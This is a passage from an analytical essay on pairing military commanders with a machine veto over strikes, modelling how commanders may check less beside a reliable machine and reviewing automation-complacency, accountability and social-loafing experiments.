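| Not covered (300 proposed) | 60 | 120 |
| All | 200 | 134 |

The overall share falls from 20% to 13.4%, but strikes outside the machine's scope get through twice as often. A force that looked only at the total would miss this increase. The change may still be a success overall, but it puts people who carry no emblem at greater risk.

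### What happens if planners propose more strikes

A commander who spends less time on each target has time for more targets. A force that trusts its safeguard may also propose doubtful targets that it would once have left alone. If proposals rise by half and the mix stays the same, planners propose 1,500 wrongful strikes instead of 1,000. The human and machine together let through 13.4% of them, or 201, which erases the gain over the human alone, who let through 200 of the original 1,000. Three times as many strikes outside the machine's scope also get through (180 instead of 60). The force might not notice, because the share of wrongful strikes that get through is still 13.4%.

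*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) gives a reason to expect more proposals. It models a worker with fixed hours who wants to complete as many successful projects as possible. The worker sets up each project, lets an AI attempt it, and then chooses how long to spend reviewing the result. In the model, as the AI improves, the worker's best plan is to review each project for less time and take on more of them, even if the worker knows exactly how good the AI is.

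Qi and Wang emphasise that successes rise. Their equation also implies that, as long as the worker still reviews at all, a better AI raises the failure rate per project. If setting up a project takes one unit of time, a worker without AI fails on about 32% of projects. With an AI that gets half of them right unaided, the worker stops reviewing, completes a little over twice as many projects and fails on 50%. The number of successes rises by more than half, while the number of failures more than triples.

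This trade-off suits a firm that merely earns nothing from a failed project, but it would be terrible where each failure is an unlawful killing. Commanders aren't paid per strike, however, and the number of strikes also depends on the enemy, the supply of weapons and orders from above. The model shows only that a force could lose the benefit of a machine key this way even if nobody misjudges the machine.

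### Why a rational commander might check less

The drop from 80% to 60% was an assumption. To see where such a drop might come from, suppose a commander chooses how much effort, e, to put into checking a strike. Each unit of effort costs c in time and fatigue. The chance that the strike is wrongful is p, and L is what the commander personally stands to lose if a wrongful strike goes ahead, including remorse and damage to a career. Each unit of effort removes the same proportion of the remaining mistakes, so the commander misses a share exp(−ke) of wrongful strikes, where k measures how productive the effort is. The commander chooses e to minimise

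pL(1 − m)exp(−ke) + ce.

The first term is the expected loss from wrongful strikes that get past both checks, and the second is the cost of checking. At the minimum, the last bit of effort saves exactly what it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − m)exp(−ke) = c/(kpL).

The left side is the share of wrongful strikes that pass both checks, and the right side does not contain m. So as long as the commander makes any effort at all, a better machine does not change that share, because the commander's reduced effort fully offsets the improvement.

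The reason is that a machine that stops half of the commander's mistakes also halves the value of each minute spent looking for them. The commander therefore stops looking sooner, at the point where misses have doubled. For a commander who misses 20% when working alone, c/(kpL) is 0.2, and the model gives these results:

| Machine stops (m) | Commander stops | Share passing both |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 80% | 20% |
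| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 75% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 0% | 5% |

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, found the same pattern among people who jointly keep a computer system running. When reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, each person cuts back by exactly as much as the others contribute. The person who gains the most relative to the burden of the effort does all the work, and the rest free ride. The two keys fit this case because the logarithm of the product of their miss rates is a sum. The machine supplies a fixed amount of "effort", and the commander cuts back by the same amount. Varian also found that adding more people of the same kind leaves reliability unchanged. A second machine would add nothing until the two machines together were good enough for the commander to stop checking.

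### When the pair is worse than the human alone

So far we have assumed that the commander feels the full loss and judges the machine correctly. If either assumption fails, the pair can do worse than the commander alone.

Suppose a moral buffer makes the commander feel only half the loss. Halving L doubles c/(kpL), so 40% of wrongful strikes get through instead of 20%. Improving the machine doesn't change that share until m reaches 0.6, when the commander stops checking. The share then falls as m rises, but it stays above 20% until m reaches 0.8, so the machine has to outperform the original commander before it does any good.

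Overrating the machine is just as harmful. If the machine stops 50% of the commander's misses but the commander believes it stops 75%, the commander makes only enough effort to stop 20% of wrongful strikes, and 40% get past both commander and machine. Qi and Wang prove a similar result: a worker who overrates the AI by enough does worse with it than without it over some range of AI quality, and a better AI can then lower total output.

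Underrating the machine is much safer than overrating it. A commander who thinks the machine is useless still stops 80% of wrongful strikes, and with m at 0.5 only 10% get through. Qi and Wang's worker loses output by underrating the AI, because the extra reviewing takes time from other projects. Similarly, a commander who underrates the machine approves lawful strikes more slowly, which may matter a great deal in battle.

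Experience may not correct these beliefs. Qi and Wang point out that people often learn whether an AI was right only when they followed it. A commander with a machine key hears about every strike it blocks, but may never learn that a strike it allowed was wrongful. This makes the machine's successes more visible than its failures, so commanders will tend to overrate it.

Once m passes 0.8, even a commander who feels the full loss stops checking, but the pair is safer anyway. At m = 0.95, only 5% of wrongful strikes get through. But because the commander approves everything, the machine is the only check left. If an enemy jams its sensors, or someone loads an old list of hospitals, nothing else will stop a wrongful strike until the force discovers the fault.

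The benefit of a machine check depends heavily on whether commanders know what the machine covers. With the machine that covers 70% of mistakes and stops 95% of those, the model predicts that if commanders cannot direct their checking, 20% of all wrongful strikes get through, including about 60% of those outside the machine's scope. If they can check for the two kinds of mistake separately, and would miss 20% of either kind when working alone, they stop checking for the kind the machine covers and check for the other as carefully as ever. The overall share then falls to 9.5%, and nobody is in more danger than they would be without the machine. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, likewise recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can then direct their checking.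 This favours a short, well-publicised list like MinAI's over a governor that assesses everything moderately well.

### How much depends on the formula

The break-even condition follows from arithmetic, so it holds however people behave. The drop in effort is also fairly general, because a commander who cares only about the consequences of wrongful strikes and about saving effort has less reason to check when a machine will catch some of the mistakes. The result that this drop completely offsets the machine's benefit is much less general. It requires that each unit of effort removes the same proportion of the remaining mistakes (the exponential form) and that every unit is equally burdensome.

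Suppose instead that each minute of checking is more tiring than the last, so the burden rises with the square of effort. A commander who stops 80% of wrongful strikes alone then stops about 70% beside a machine with m = 0.5. About 15% get past both checks, so half of the machine's potential benefit remains. This commander never stops checking completely, because the first few minutes are barely tiring.

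Or suppose the commander either reads the whole file and stops 80% of wrongful strikes, or doesn't read it and stops none. A machine with m = 0.5 halves the value of reading. If reading is still worthwhile, the commander keeps doing it and only 10% of wrongful strikes get through. Otherwise the commander stops reading and 50% get through, compared with 20% for the commander alone, even with no moral buffer and no mistaken beliefs.

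A debate about guards at nuclear plants depended on a very similar choice of formula. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged American nuclear plants to hire more guards. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the plants less secure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises his three reasons: supposedly separate safeguards can fail together, people shirk when others are also checking, and people who feel safer take more risks. Norman suspected shirking in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches were apparently upside down although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. That is a guess about one accident, and reviewers can miss a switch for many other reasons.

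In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) showed that the force's effectiveness then falls to zero at six guards. When Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every added guard, the force became far more effective than it ever was in Sagan's version, and its effectiveness never collapsed. He found multiplication more plausible because many sites around the world employ large guard forces. He also suggested that larger numbers might raise individual effort, since some guards said they would probably run from an attack they had no hope of defeating, and a larger force might stand and fight.

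Even on Sagan's numbers, two guards are safer than one. Each guard in a pair is 60% effective, so together they miss 16% of threats, while a guard alone misses 25%. His formula gives worrying results only with more guards, so it is a weak argument against a second check. His other two reasons apply equally to a pair. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of the three hypotheses.

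Bunn concluded that nobody could work out the shape of the curve from first principles, and proposed measuring it in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already had to stage. The effort model needs measurement too, because it shows that a complete offset is possible even if nobody is foolish or wicked, but not how large the offset is.

### Offsets on the road

The longest argument about the size of an offset concerns cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the American safety rules of the 1960s, which required seat belts and other devices in new cars. He concluded that the rules had not reduced road deaths, because better-protected drivers drove more recklessly. His figures suggested that the rules saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths. A machine key of limited scope could shift deaths from one group to another in the same way.

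Later studies mostly found a smaller offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting but judged that the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by much less than the federal road safety agency assumed, and found no significant support for the theory that drivers compensate. According to *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, most earlier tests found some offsetting behaviour but used aggregate data, which makes it hard to tell whether individual drivers changed how they drove. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said his critics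 disputed the size of the response, not the theory.

The most reasonable expectation from the road evidence is therefore a partial offset. But a driver who takes more risks may die in a crash, while a commander who approves a wrongful strike from a distance is in no physical danger from it. In the effort model, the driver's L is large and hard to ignore, whereas the commander's depends on conscience and on what superiors choose to punish.

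### Keeping the human's stake high

Raising L is the obvious remedy, but the required increase grows steeply as m approaches 1. To keep a commander at 80% beside a machine with m = 0.5, the force would have to double the commander's loss from a wrongful strike. At m = 0.95, it would have to multiply the loss by 20. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a general version of this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* for workers who correct an AI's answers. If pay depends only on the accuracy of the final answers, the pay needed to sustain any level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. Ordinary spot checks don't help, because the AI's answer is nearly always right on the tasks the employer happens to check.

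Sharing the blame makes matters worse. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that a team cannot get efficient effort from its members merely by dividing up its output if nobody can see who did what. Border (2004) sets out the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. Since nobody knows who slacked when output falls, every member's pay has to fall by enough to deter that member from slacking. But the members divide exactly what the team produces, so their total pay falls only by the value of the lost output, which is too little to deter them all. One solution is to pay everyone a fixed sum if the team reaches its target and nothing if it misses. Rasmusen (1987) replied in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that contracts that don't divide the whole output do not generally achieve efficient effort when members dislike risk.

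Holmström's problem arises when two officers share a decision, but it need not arise when an officer shares one with a machine, because the machine isn't paid and doesn't choose how hard to work. His theorem requires at least two people, so superiors can in principle hold the officer responsible for the whole loss. In practice they may divide the blame among the officer, the programmers and the manufacturer, which would lower L just as a moral buffer does, even if the officer felt no less responsible.

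*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1981), an earlier version of the work, also analyses when monitoring is informative and therefore valuable. A machine key in the human-first arrangement can supply such information because it records the commander's decision before the machine intervenes, whereas Yin and colleagues' employer sees only the final answer. If commanders lost as much by approving a wrongful strike that the machine blocked as by approving one that went ahead, m would no longer affect their calculation. They would check as carefully as they did alone, and the force would get the machine's full benefit. Few armies would punish a harmless mistake as severely as a fatal one, but even a smaller penalty would recover part of the lost effort.

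Such a penalty applies only to mistakes that the machine catches. To keep workers making an effort however accurate the AI becomes, Yin and colleagues propose inserting a small fraction of tasks with deliberately wrong AI answers and paying a bonus to workers who correct them. Effort then depends on the number of inserted tasks and the size of the bonus rather than on the AI's accuracy. A military could similarly add fictitious wrongful strikes to the queue, including kinds the machine cannot detect, and ensure that approving one would not fire a weapon. This would work only if commanders could not tell the fictitious strikes from real ones, since otherwise they could take care only on the tests.

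## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring a machine

The effort model predicts that people check less beside a good machine, but how much less has to be measured. Psychologists began to measure this in the early 1990s, as computers took over more of the work in airliner cockpits. Their participants were mostly students or other civilians, who sat at a desktop flight simulator and watched gauges that software also monitored. None of them had to decide whether to kill anyone. But the experimenters had planned every fault, so they could count exactly how many of them the participants missed, which is seldom possible in a war.

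### How a reliable machine draws attention away

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains complacency as a way of allocating attention. A person with several jobs can look closely at only one display at a time. If a machine handles one of the jobs and rarely fails, checking it seldom turns up a problem, so the person looks elsewhere. This habit grows stronger while nothing goes wrong. The person gets no sign that they have stopped checking until the machine fails, and they may miss the failure because they are looking at something else.

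Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affected both experts and novices, and practice alone did not remove it. They concluded that automation bias also results partly from lapses in attention, because someone can look straight at a reading that contradicts the machine without taking it in.

None of this requires a moral buffer, since a commander can feel fully responsible for one strike while already looking at the next.

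### Steady and varying machines

The classic demonstration is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reported two experiments with 40 people in all. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, had already described an experiment of this design with 24 adults.

Each volunteer had three tasks on one screen. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and watched four meters for a pointer that drifted from its normal position. Software also monitored the meters, which malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. When the software detected a malfunction, it turned on a red light and fixed the problem within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the volunteer had ten seconds to notice the malfunction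 and press a key.

In one group, the software caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block for half of the people and 9 of the 16 for the rest. In the other group, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but also that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

Both groups had been equally good at watching the meters by hand. With the software running, the group whose software varied in reliability soon caught over 80% of the faults the software missed, while the group whose software was steady kept missing many more. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. Since the software caught the same share of faults on average in both groups, the difference came from the people. People and software together also did better when the software's reliability varied.

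Surprisingly, people with the steady machine did no better when it caught 9 faults than when it caught 14. Parasuraman and colleagues inferred that people decide early what to expect from a machine that always behaves the same way, then stop revising that judgment. But each level had so few volunteers that the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. They also shut the software off for the last 20 minutes. The people who had grown used to a steady machine improved but never caught up with the others.

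In the 1993 article, however, volunteers detected faults very efficiently when watching the meters was their only task, whether or not the machine's reliability varied. A commander with all afternoon to consider one strike is closer to this condition, while one who clears dozens of targets an hour and also answers a radio is closer to the volunteers with three tasks. The loss of vigilance beside a machine key therefore probably depends heavily on the pace of work.

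### What it means to rely on silence

The green light in this experiment stayed on both when nothing was wrong and when the software had missed a fault. Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, named the two ways people can depend on a warning system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is relaxing when it doesn't. A person can do one without the other. For example, a driver may ignore a seat-belt alarm that goes off whenever there is shopping on the seat, yet never check the oil because the oil light is off.

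In Meyer's scheme, false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed dangers mainly reduce reliance. Later experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) suggested that false alarms can reduce both. If so, a machine key that often blocks lawful strikes might make commanders check more for themselves, but it would also make them more inclined to override it.

A machine key involves reliance almost exclusively. In the earlier example, it blocked one approved strike in 200. The commander's compliance hardly matters in that case, because a true veto stops the weapon whether or not the commander agrees. In the other 199, the machine does nothing, and the risk is that the commander expected this and looked less carefully. The main concern is therefore omission errors. Experiments in which people follow wrong advice measure compliance, so they are much less informative about a veto.

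The timing of the machine's check also matters. Volunteers at the simulator could see the green light while they decided whether to look at the meters, just as a commander in a machine-first arrangement can see the machine's verdict while deciding. In a human-first arrangement, the commander can only expect that the machine would object to a bad decision. The cockpit experiments did not test whether that expectation relaxes people as much as a green light does.

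### Omission and commission errors

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of the same cockpit tasks with and without an automated aid. Their 80 students flew eight short simulated flights with 100 events in all, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a marker on the map. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

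Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the headline results. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time. The fuller figures come from Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA:

| Average per student | Without the aid | With the aid |
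|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | Not applicable | 3.92 |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The first row shows a large loss of vigilance. In terms of the break-even condition, h is 0.97 and h′ is about 0.59, so a machine would have to catch about 93% of the events these students missed to restore the old level of safety. The aid announced 94% of events. If the events it missed were typical, about 2.4% of events would get past both the aid and the student, compared with 3% for a student alone, so the loss of vigilance would cancel most of the machine's benefit.

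The last two rows are more favourable to the aid. Students who had it handled ordinary events much better and scored five points higher overall, even with the errors it led them into. Unaided students did nearly perfectly on the six unannounced events but much less well on ordinary ones, partly because of the scoring. Any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, even pressing the wrong button, whereas only a correct response counted on ordinary events. The experiment leaves little doubt that vigilance fell, but whether a student with the aid was safer than one without it depends on which errors matter most.

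Cummings cites the same experiment for a stronger claim, that 39 out of 40 people made commission errors and "almost always followed incorrect automated directives". Skitka's figures support a much weaker claim. Of 39 people, 38 followed at least one wrong instruction, but only nine followed all six, and ten followed two or fewer. These are commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction, and a machine that can only refuse gives no instruction to fire.

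Some less famous results bear more directly on a machine key. On average, the students thought that the aid announced only 81% of events. This was an underestimate, yet they still relaxed. Under the effort model, people who underrate a machine should stay careful. These students behaved as if they knew in general that the aid was fallible but didn't apply this to the gauge in front of them.

Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map also made more errors of both kinds. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. This resembles a moral buffer, although the responsibility was for watching a dial and nobody came to harm. The students also answered after the flights, so those who knew they had been inattentive may have been describing their behavior rather than its cause.

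Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In another study that Aviation Today described, pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. The pilots were responding to an alarm, so the study doesn't show how people act when a machine gives no warning. But the mismatch between their answers and their actions suggests that asking commanders how carefully they would check is a poor way to find out.

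### Whether looking less is a mistake

Neville Moray, another engineering psychologist, objected that nobody can call a person complacent without first working out how often that person should check the machine. Someone who checks a very reliable machine as often as an unreliable one wastes attention that other tasks need. Even a person who checks as often as they should will miss some faults, so a missed fault does not prove complacency.

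In Parasuraman's experiment, a fault that nobody caught lasted ten seconds, so a volunteer had to glance at the meters at least every ten seconds, or 60 times in a ten-minute block, to be sure of seeing every fault. With the better of the two steady machines, those 60 glances would have revealed two faults that the software had missed. A volunteer who looked every 20 seconds would have caught about half of the missed faults, and one who looked every 30 seconds about a third. Such a volunteer would score very low, but could hardly be said to have stopped paying attention, especially since the experimenters had said to focus on other things.

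Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modeled the best pattern of looking in this kind of simulation and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People with a steady, highly reliable machine monitored less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Under the model, the best pattern was the same however reliable the machine was. That result depends on the penalties set in the model for looking and for missing a fault, so it may not hold for strikes.

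In both experiments, the people who noticed fewer faults did no measurably better at their other tasks, which suggests that they had not simply moved their attention somewhere more useful. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the volunteers with the steady machine and those with the varying machine on either the joystick or the fuel task. Skitka's students followed the moving target no better with the aid than without it, and reported trying just as hard. Small gains could have gone undetected, however.

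In a related criticism, Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people miss what an alerting system misses, and so lead to the wrong remedy. People may have looked carefully and then treated the machine's silence as evidence that nothing was there. Suppose a commander in a machine-first arrangement sees a blurred building and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is a clinic. The machine detects 95% of clinics, never raises a false alarm, and stays silent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the building is a clinic falls to 0.01/0.81, or about 1.2%. Approving the strike may then seem reasonable. But the calculation assumes that the machine is as good at detecting clinics in blurred images as in clear ones. If the blur also prevents the machine from recognizing a clinic, its silence is almost no evidence, and the chance is still close to 20%.

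The objection weakens the case for the word "complacency" more than it weakens the measurements. Students did miss far more of the same events when they had an aid, and the break-even condition applies whether or not they were being sensible. But if commanders are already dividing their attention sensibly among too many targets, telling them to be more vigilant will achieve little, and giving them fewer targets, or more reason to care about each one, might help much more.

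### Accountability

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested one such reason, having to justify oneself, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the flight experiment that Cummings uses to support her argument. Students made fewer errors of both kinds and did better on the whole task when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is the most encouraging result for a machine key because omission errors also fell.

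The effect seen in students was not clearly repeated in professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a similar test, and making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful pilots anyway. An interview with a researcher perhaps adds little accountability for someone whose licence is always at stake. Commanders resemble pilots more than students in this respect, so having to sign a new form may have little effect on them. A review of what they looked at before approving would be closer to what worked with the students.

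### Training and exposure to failure

Skitka also tested three kinds of training on 144 students, some of whom worked in pairs. Some students learned that they could check the aid against the instruments, some learned that they must, and others learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

The lesson about errors cut commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of 6, from 3.84 with the ordinary training. Neither the order to verify nor the on-screen prompt made a reliable difference. Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6 whatever the training. One likely reason is that an instruction from the aid prompts people to remember the lesson, but they get no such cue when the aid is silent. This casts doubt on the hope, expressed in the Political Declaration, that training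 will mitigate automation bias, at least for a safeguard that is nearly always silent.

Letting people see a machine fail is a more promising way to get them to check it than telling them it can fail. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a process-control simulation, and measured how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the participants looked up. This measure partly answers Moray, because it sets a standard for adequate checking. People who had seen the aid make some wrong diagnoses during training checked more afterwards than people who had only been told it could be wrong, though many still checked too little.

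Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with such an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures affected people more than periods when the aid worked correctly did. Some people who followed a wrong diagnosis had looked at the contradictory information without registering it, so anyone relying on a log of which screens a commander opened would overestimate how much the commander had checked.

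A force could use this by letting commanders see the machine key miss wrongful strikes in exercises. The fictitious strikes described earlier would work if the machine let some wrongful ones through and the commander learned of it the same day. Real operations seldom provide such feedback.

### Varying the machine

Varying a machine's reliability kept volunteers alert in a 1993 study, and later work supports the finding. Kahn and colleagues, who had West Point cadets identify military targets in a May 2025 experiment, quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera. The review found that people consistently made more errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. But no force could defend making a machine key worse at random to keep commanders attentive, because the extra wrongful strikes the machine let through might well outnumber those the commanders caught.

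Taking the machine away for a while is a safer way to get some of the same effect. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three simulator tasks for ten minutes and then handed it back, repeating this four times. People did better on some of the remaining tasks while they had help, and showed no lasting loss of skill when they resumed the automated task. This is weak evidence because each group had only six people, but it suggests that frequent switching does little harm. Commanders could work through some exercises without the machine key, which would also let the force measure h, the share of wrongful strikes that commanders stop alone.

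### Newer machines

Most of these results are more than 15 years old, and the automation in them did one narrow task with fairly constant reliability. Language models do many tasks, and their reliability varies from one question to the next in ways that users can't easily see. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used such tools at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more, as one would expect from the older experiments. But the survey did not count errors, and it relied on people's own accounts of their thinking, which the engine-fire experiment with pilots showed to be unreliable.

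Researchers have recently studied in the laboratory how long people take to notice that a machine has become less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* reanalyses an experiment that Tan and colleagues reported in 2026. In the experiment, people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of automation that became less reliable without warning. The paper estimates how far reliability had to fall within a given period of monitoring for someone to have a 50% chance of reporting a failure.

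A force that uses a machine key needs the same figure for its commanders. If someone loads an old list of hospitals, the machine will keep running normally while it protects fewer and fewer of the right buildings. The inspectors could at least check the machine's verdict against the screen in their hands, but a commander who approves a strike on a clinic and gets no warning from the machine may have nothing to check it against until someone reports from the ground.

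## Experiments in which two checkers share one task

The volunteers in the cockpit experiments relaxed when a machine did part of their job. A machine key is more like a second checker, which examines the same decision and can stop it independently. Psychologists have studied how people behave when they share a task with a second checker, but that checker was usually another person.

In these experiments, researchers mostly looked for social loafing, the loss of effort on a shared task. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when others are doing it too. They also pay less attention. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people working in threes made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when trying to spot brief flashes on a screen.

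Karau and Williams (1993) pooled the research on loafing and proposed that people work at a shared task only as far as they expect their own effort to help bring about something they value. Loafing is therefore strongest when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the task seems unimportant, when a partner is expected to do well, and when one person's work duplicates another's.

With a machine key, some of these conditions discourage loafing and others encourage it. Deciding whether to kill people is not trivial, and a force can record who approved each strike, so a commander has reasons not to loaf. But the machine will probably be good at whatever it checks, and the commander's work on those points duplicates the machine's. People can also work harder with others than alone, for example to make up for a weak partner, which psychologists call social compensation.

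### Two people watching the same automation

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested whether a second person would catch what an automated aid missed. They used the simulated flights described earlier, with 48 students flying alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student steered with the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The other watched for events while working through a sheet of two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

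The aid failed to announce six events, and the pairs did not miss significantly fewer of them than students flying alone. The average number missed was 1.85, or 31%. If two students had each missed 31% independently, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. The experimenters did not measure how much each student looked at the instruments. The students may have loafed, the multiplication may have used up the co-pilot's attention, or both students may have trusted the aid.

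In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) of the Technical University of Berlin then measured checking directly. They had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. The participants calculated orders for chemicals, changed the coolant, and supervised software that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers (for example, "temperature high"). To verify a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings. If they clicked on nothing within five seconds, the case disappeared.

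Some participants believed that they alone were checking the software. The others believed that the person at the next workstation was checking it too, and that only the team's result would count. They could not see what their partner had checked.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 cases on average, while people with a partner checked 85, a quarter fewer. The gap widened during the session because those working alone checked slightly more over time and those with a partner slightly less. Between them, the two members of a pair checked 125 different cases on average, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

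Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person, but their averages suggest a smaller loss. Two people who each checked as much as someone working alone, and chose their cases independently, would have covered about 137 cases between them. The real pairs averaged 125, so they lost about half of the possible gain to loafing. The experiment had too few participants to reliably distinguish losing half the gain from losing all of it.

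*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), later work by the same team, reports two experiments that also counted the failures people caught. Participants did several tasks at once, including monitoring automation that sometimes failed. Those who had a partner and thought only the team's performance would be evaluated made significantly fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the failures. The pairs did no better than one person working alone.

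The commander in the earlier example went from stopping 80% of wrongful strikes to stopping 60%, which is also a 25% drop, so that example was about as pessimistic as these results. It shows how a pair can do little better than one person without either member being grossly negligent. Two people who each independently catch 60% of errors catch 84% between them, only slightly more than one person who catches 80%.

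However, both members of a human pair loaf, whereas software does not get worse at checking when a commander is also checking. Suppose a commander catches 80% of wrongful strikes when working alone, but only 60% when software also checks. If the software stops 80% of the strikes the commander misses, 8% get through instead of 20%. The drop in one person's vigilance may carry over to a machine key, but the finding that a pair is no better than one person probably does not.

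### Individual feedback

Cymek's 2018 experiments also included people who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. These people checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their pairs did better than one person. They had the same tasks and the same partner as the other paired group, so that group's loafing must have been at least partly due to motivation, not just to having too much to do.

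When the human checks first, a force could likewise tell each commander how many wrongful strikes they had approved, including those the machine blocked.

This remedy is less certain to work in practice. The participants expected feedback once, at the end of a single session, whereas commanders would get it repeatedly and might stop caring about it. Commanders may also respond like the airline pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues, whose performance did not change significantly when they were made accountable. And feedback can cover only the mistakes that somebody discovers, so it would encourage commanders to look for what the machine detects but would do little for the people the machine does not detect.

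### Checking after someone else

The partners in the chemical-plant experiments worked at the same time, but many real double checks happen in sequence. The person who checks second often knows what the first person decided.

Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied this with a simulated chemical plant in which people did three tasks at once, one of them quality control. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises the results. When people who checked second could see the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, they checked much less than people working alone and missed more defects. They did not put the saved effort into the task they alone were responsible for. People who checked first, knowing that a partner would see their verdicts, did not loaf. The pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

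How carefully people check can depend on how good their partner seems. In an earlier experiment on checking documents, which Cymek also describes, people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed the document, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. In a test of materials inspection, second inspectors who were told their partner was highly experienced found as many flaws as those who were told nothing. The partner had found only 66% of the flaws, and seeing those misses seems to have mattered more than the description. A commander who sees a machine miss things may therefore keep checking its work, whatever the manufacturer claims, but will get few reminders to do so if the machine rarely misses anything.

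Second checkers also seem to loaf less when they have nothing else to do. In 2024 Cymek asked people to look for the letter E, and ignore the letter F, in grey, blurred images that imitated mammograms. They used the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time. Of the 320 images, 32 contained an E. In one of the two experiments, with 57 people, those who checked second saw scripted marks that supposedly came from a partner. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session and absent in the last quarter.

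The second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first searchers and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second searchers was statistically significant. When the marks stopped, the second searchers found an average of 3.05 of the nine remaining targets, almost the same as the 3.21 found by people working alone. They also raised fewer false alarms, perhaps because they were less willing to mark something their partner had left unmarked. In a strike decision, a person with the same reluctance would object less often after the machine had cleared the strike, and would withhold some justified objections.

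### Checking after a robot

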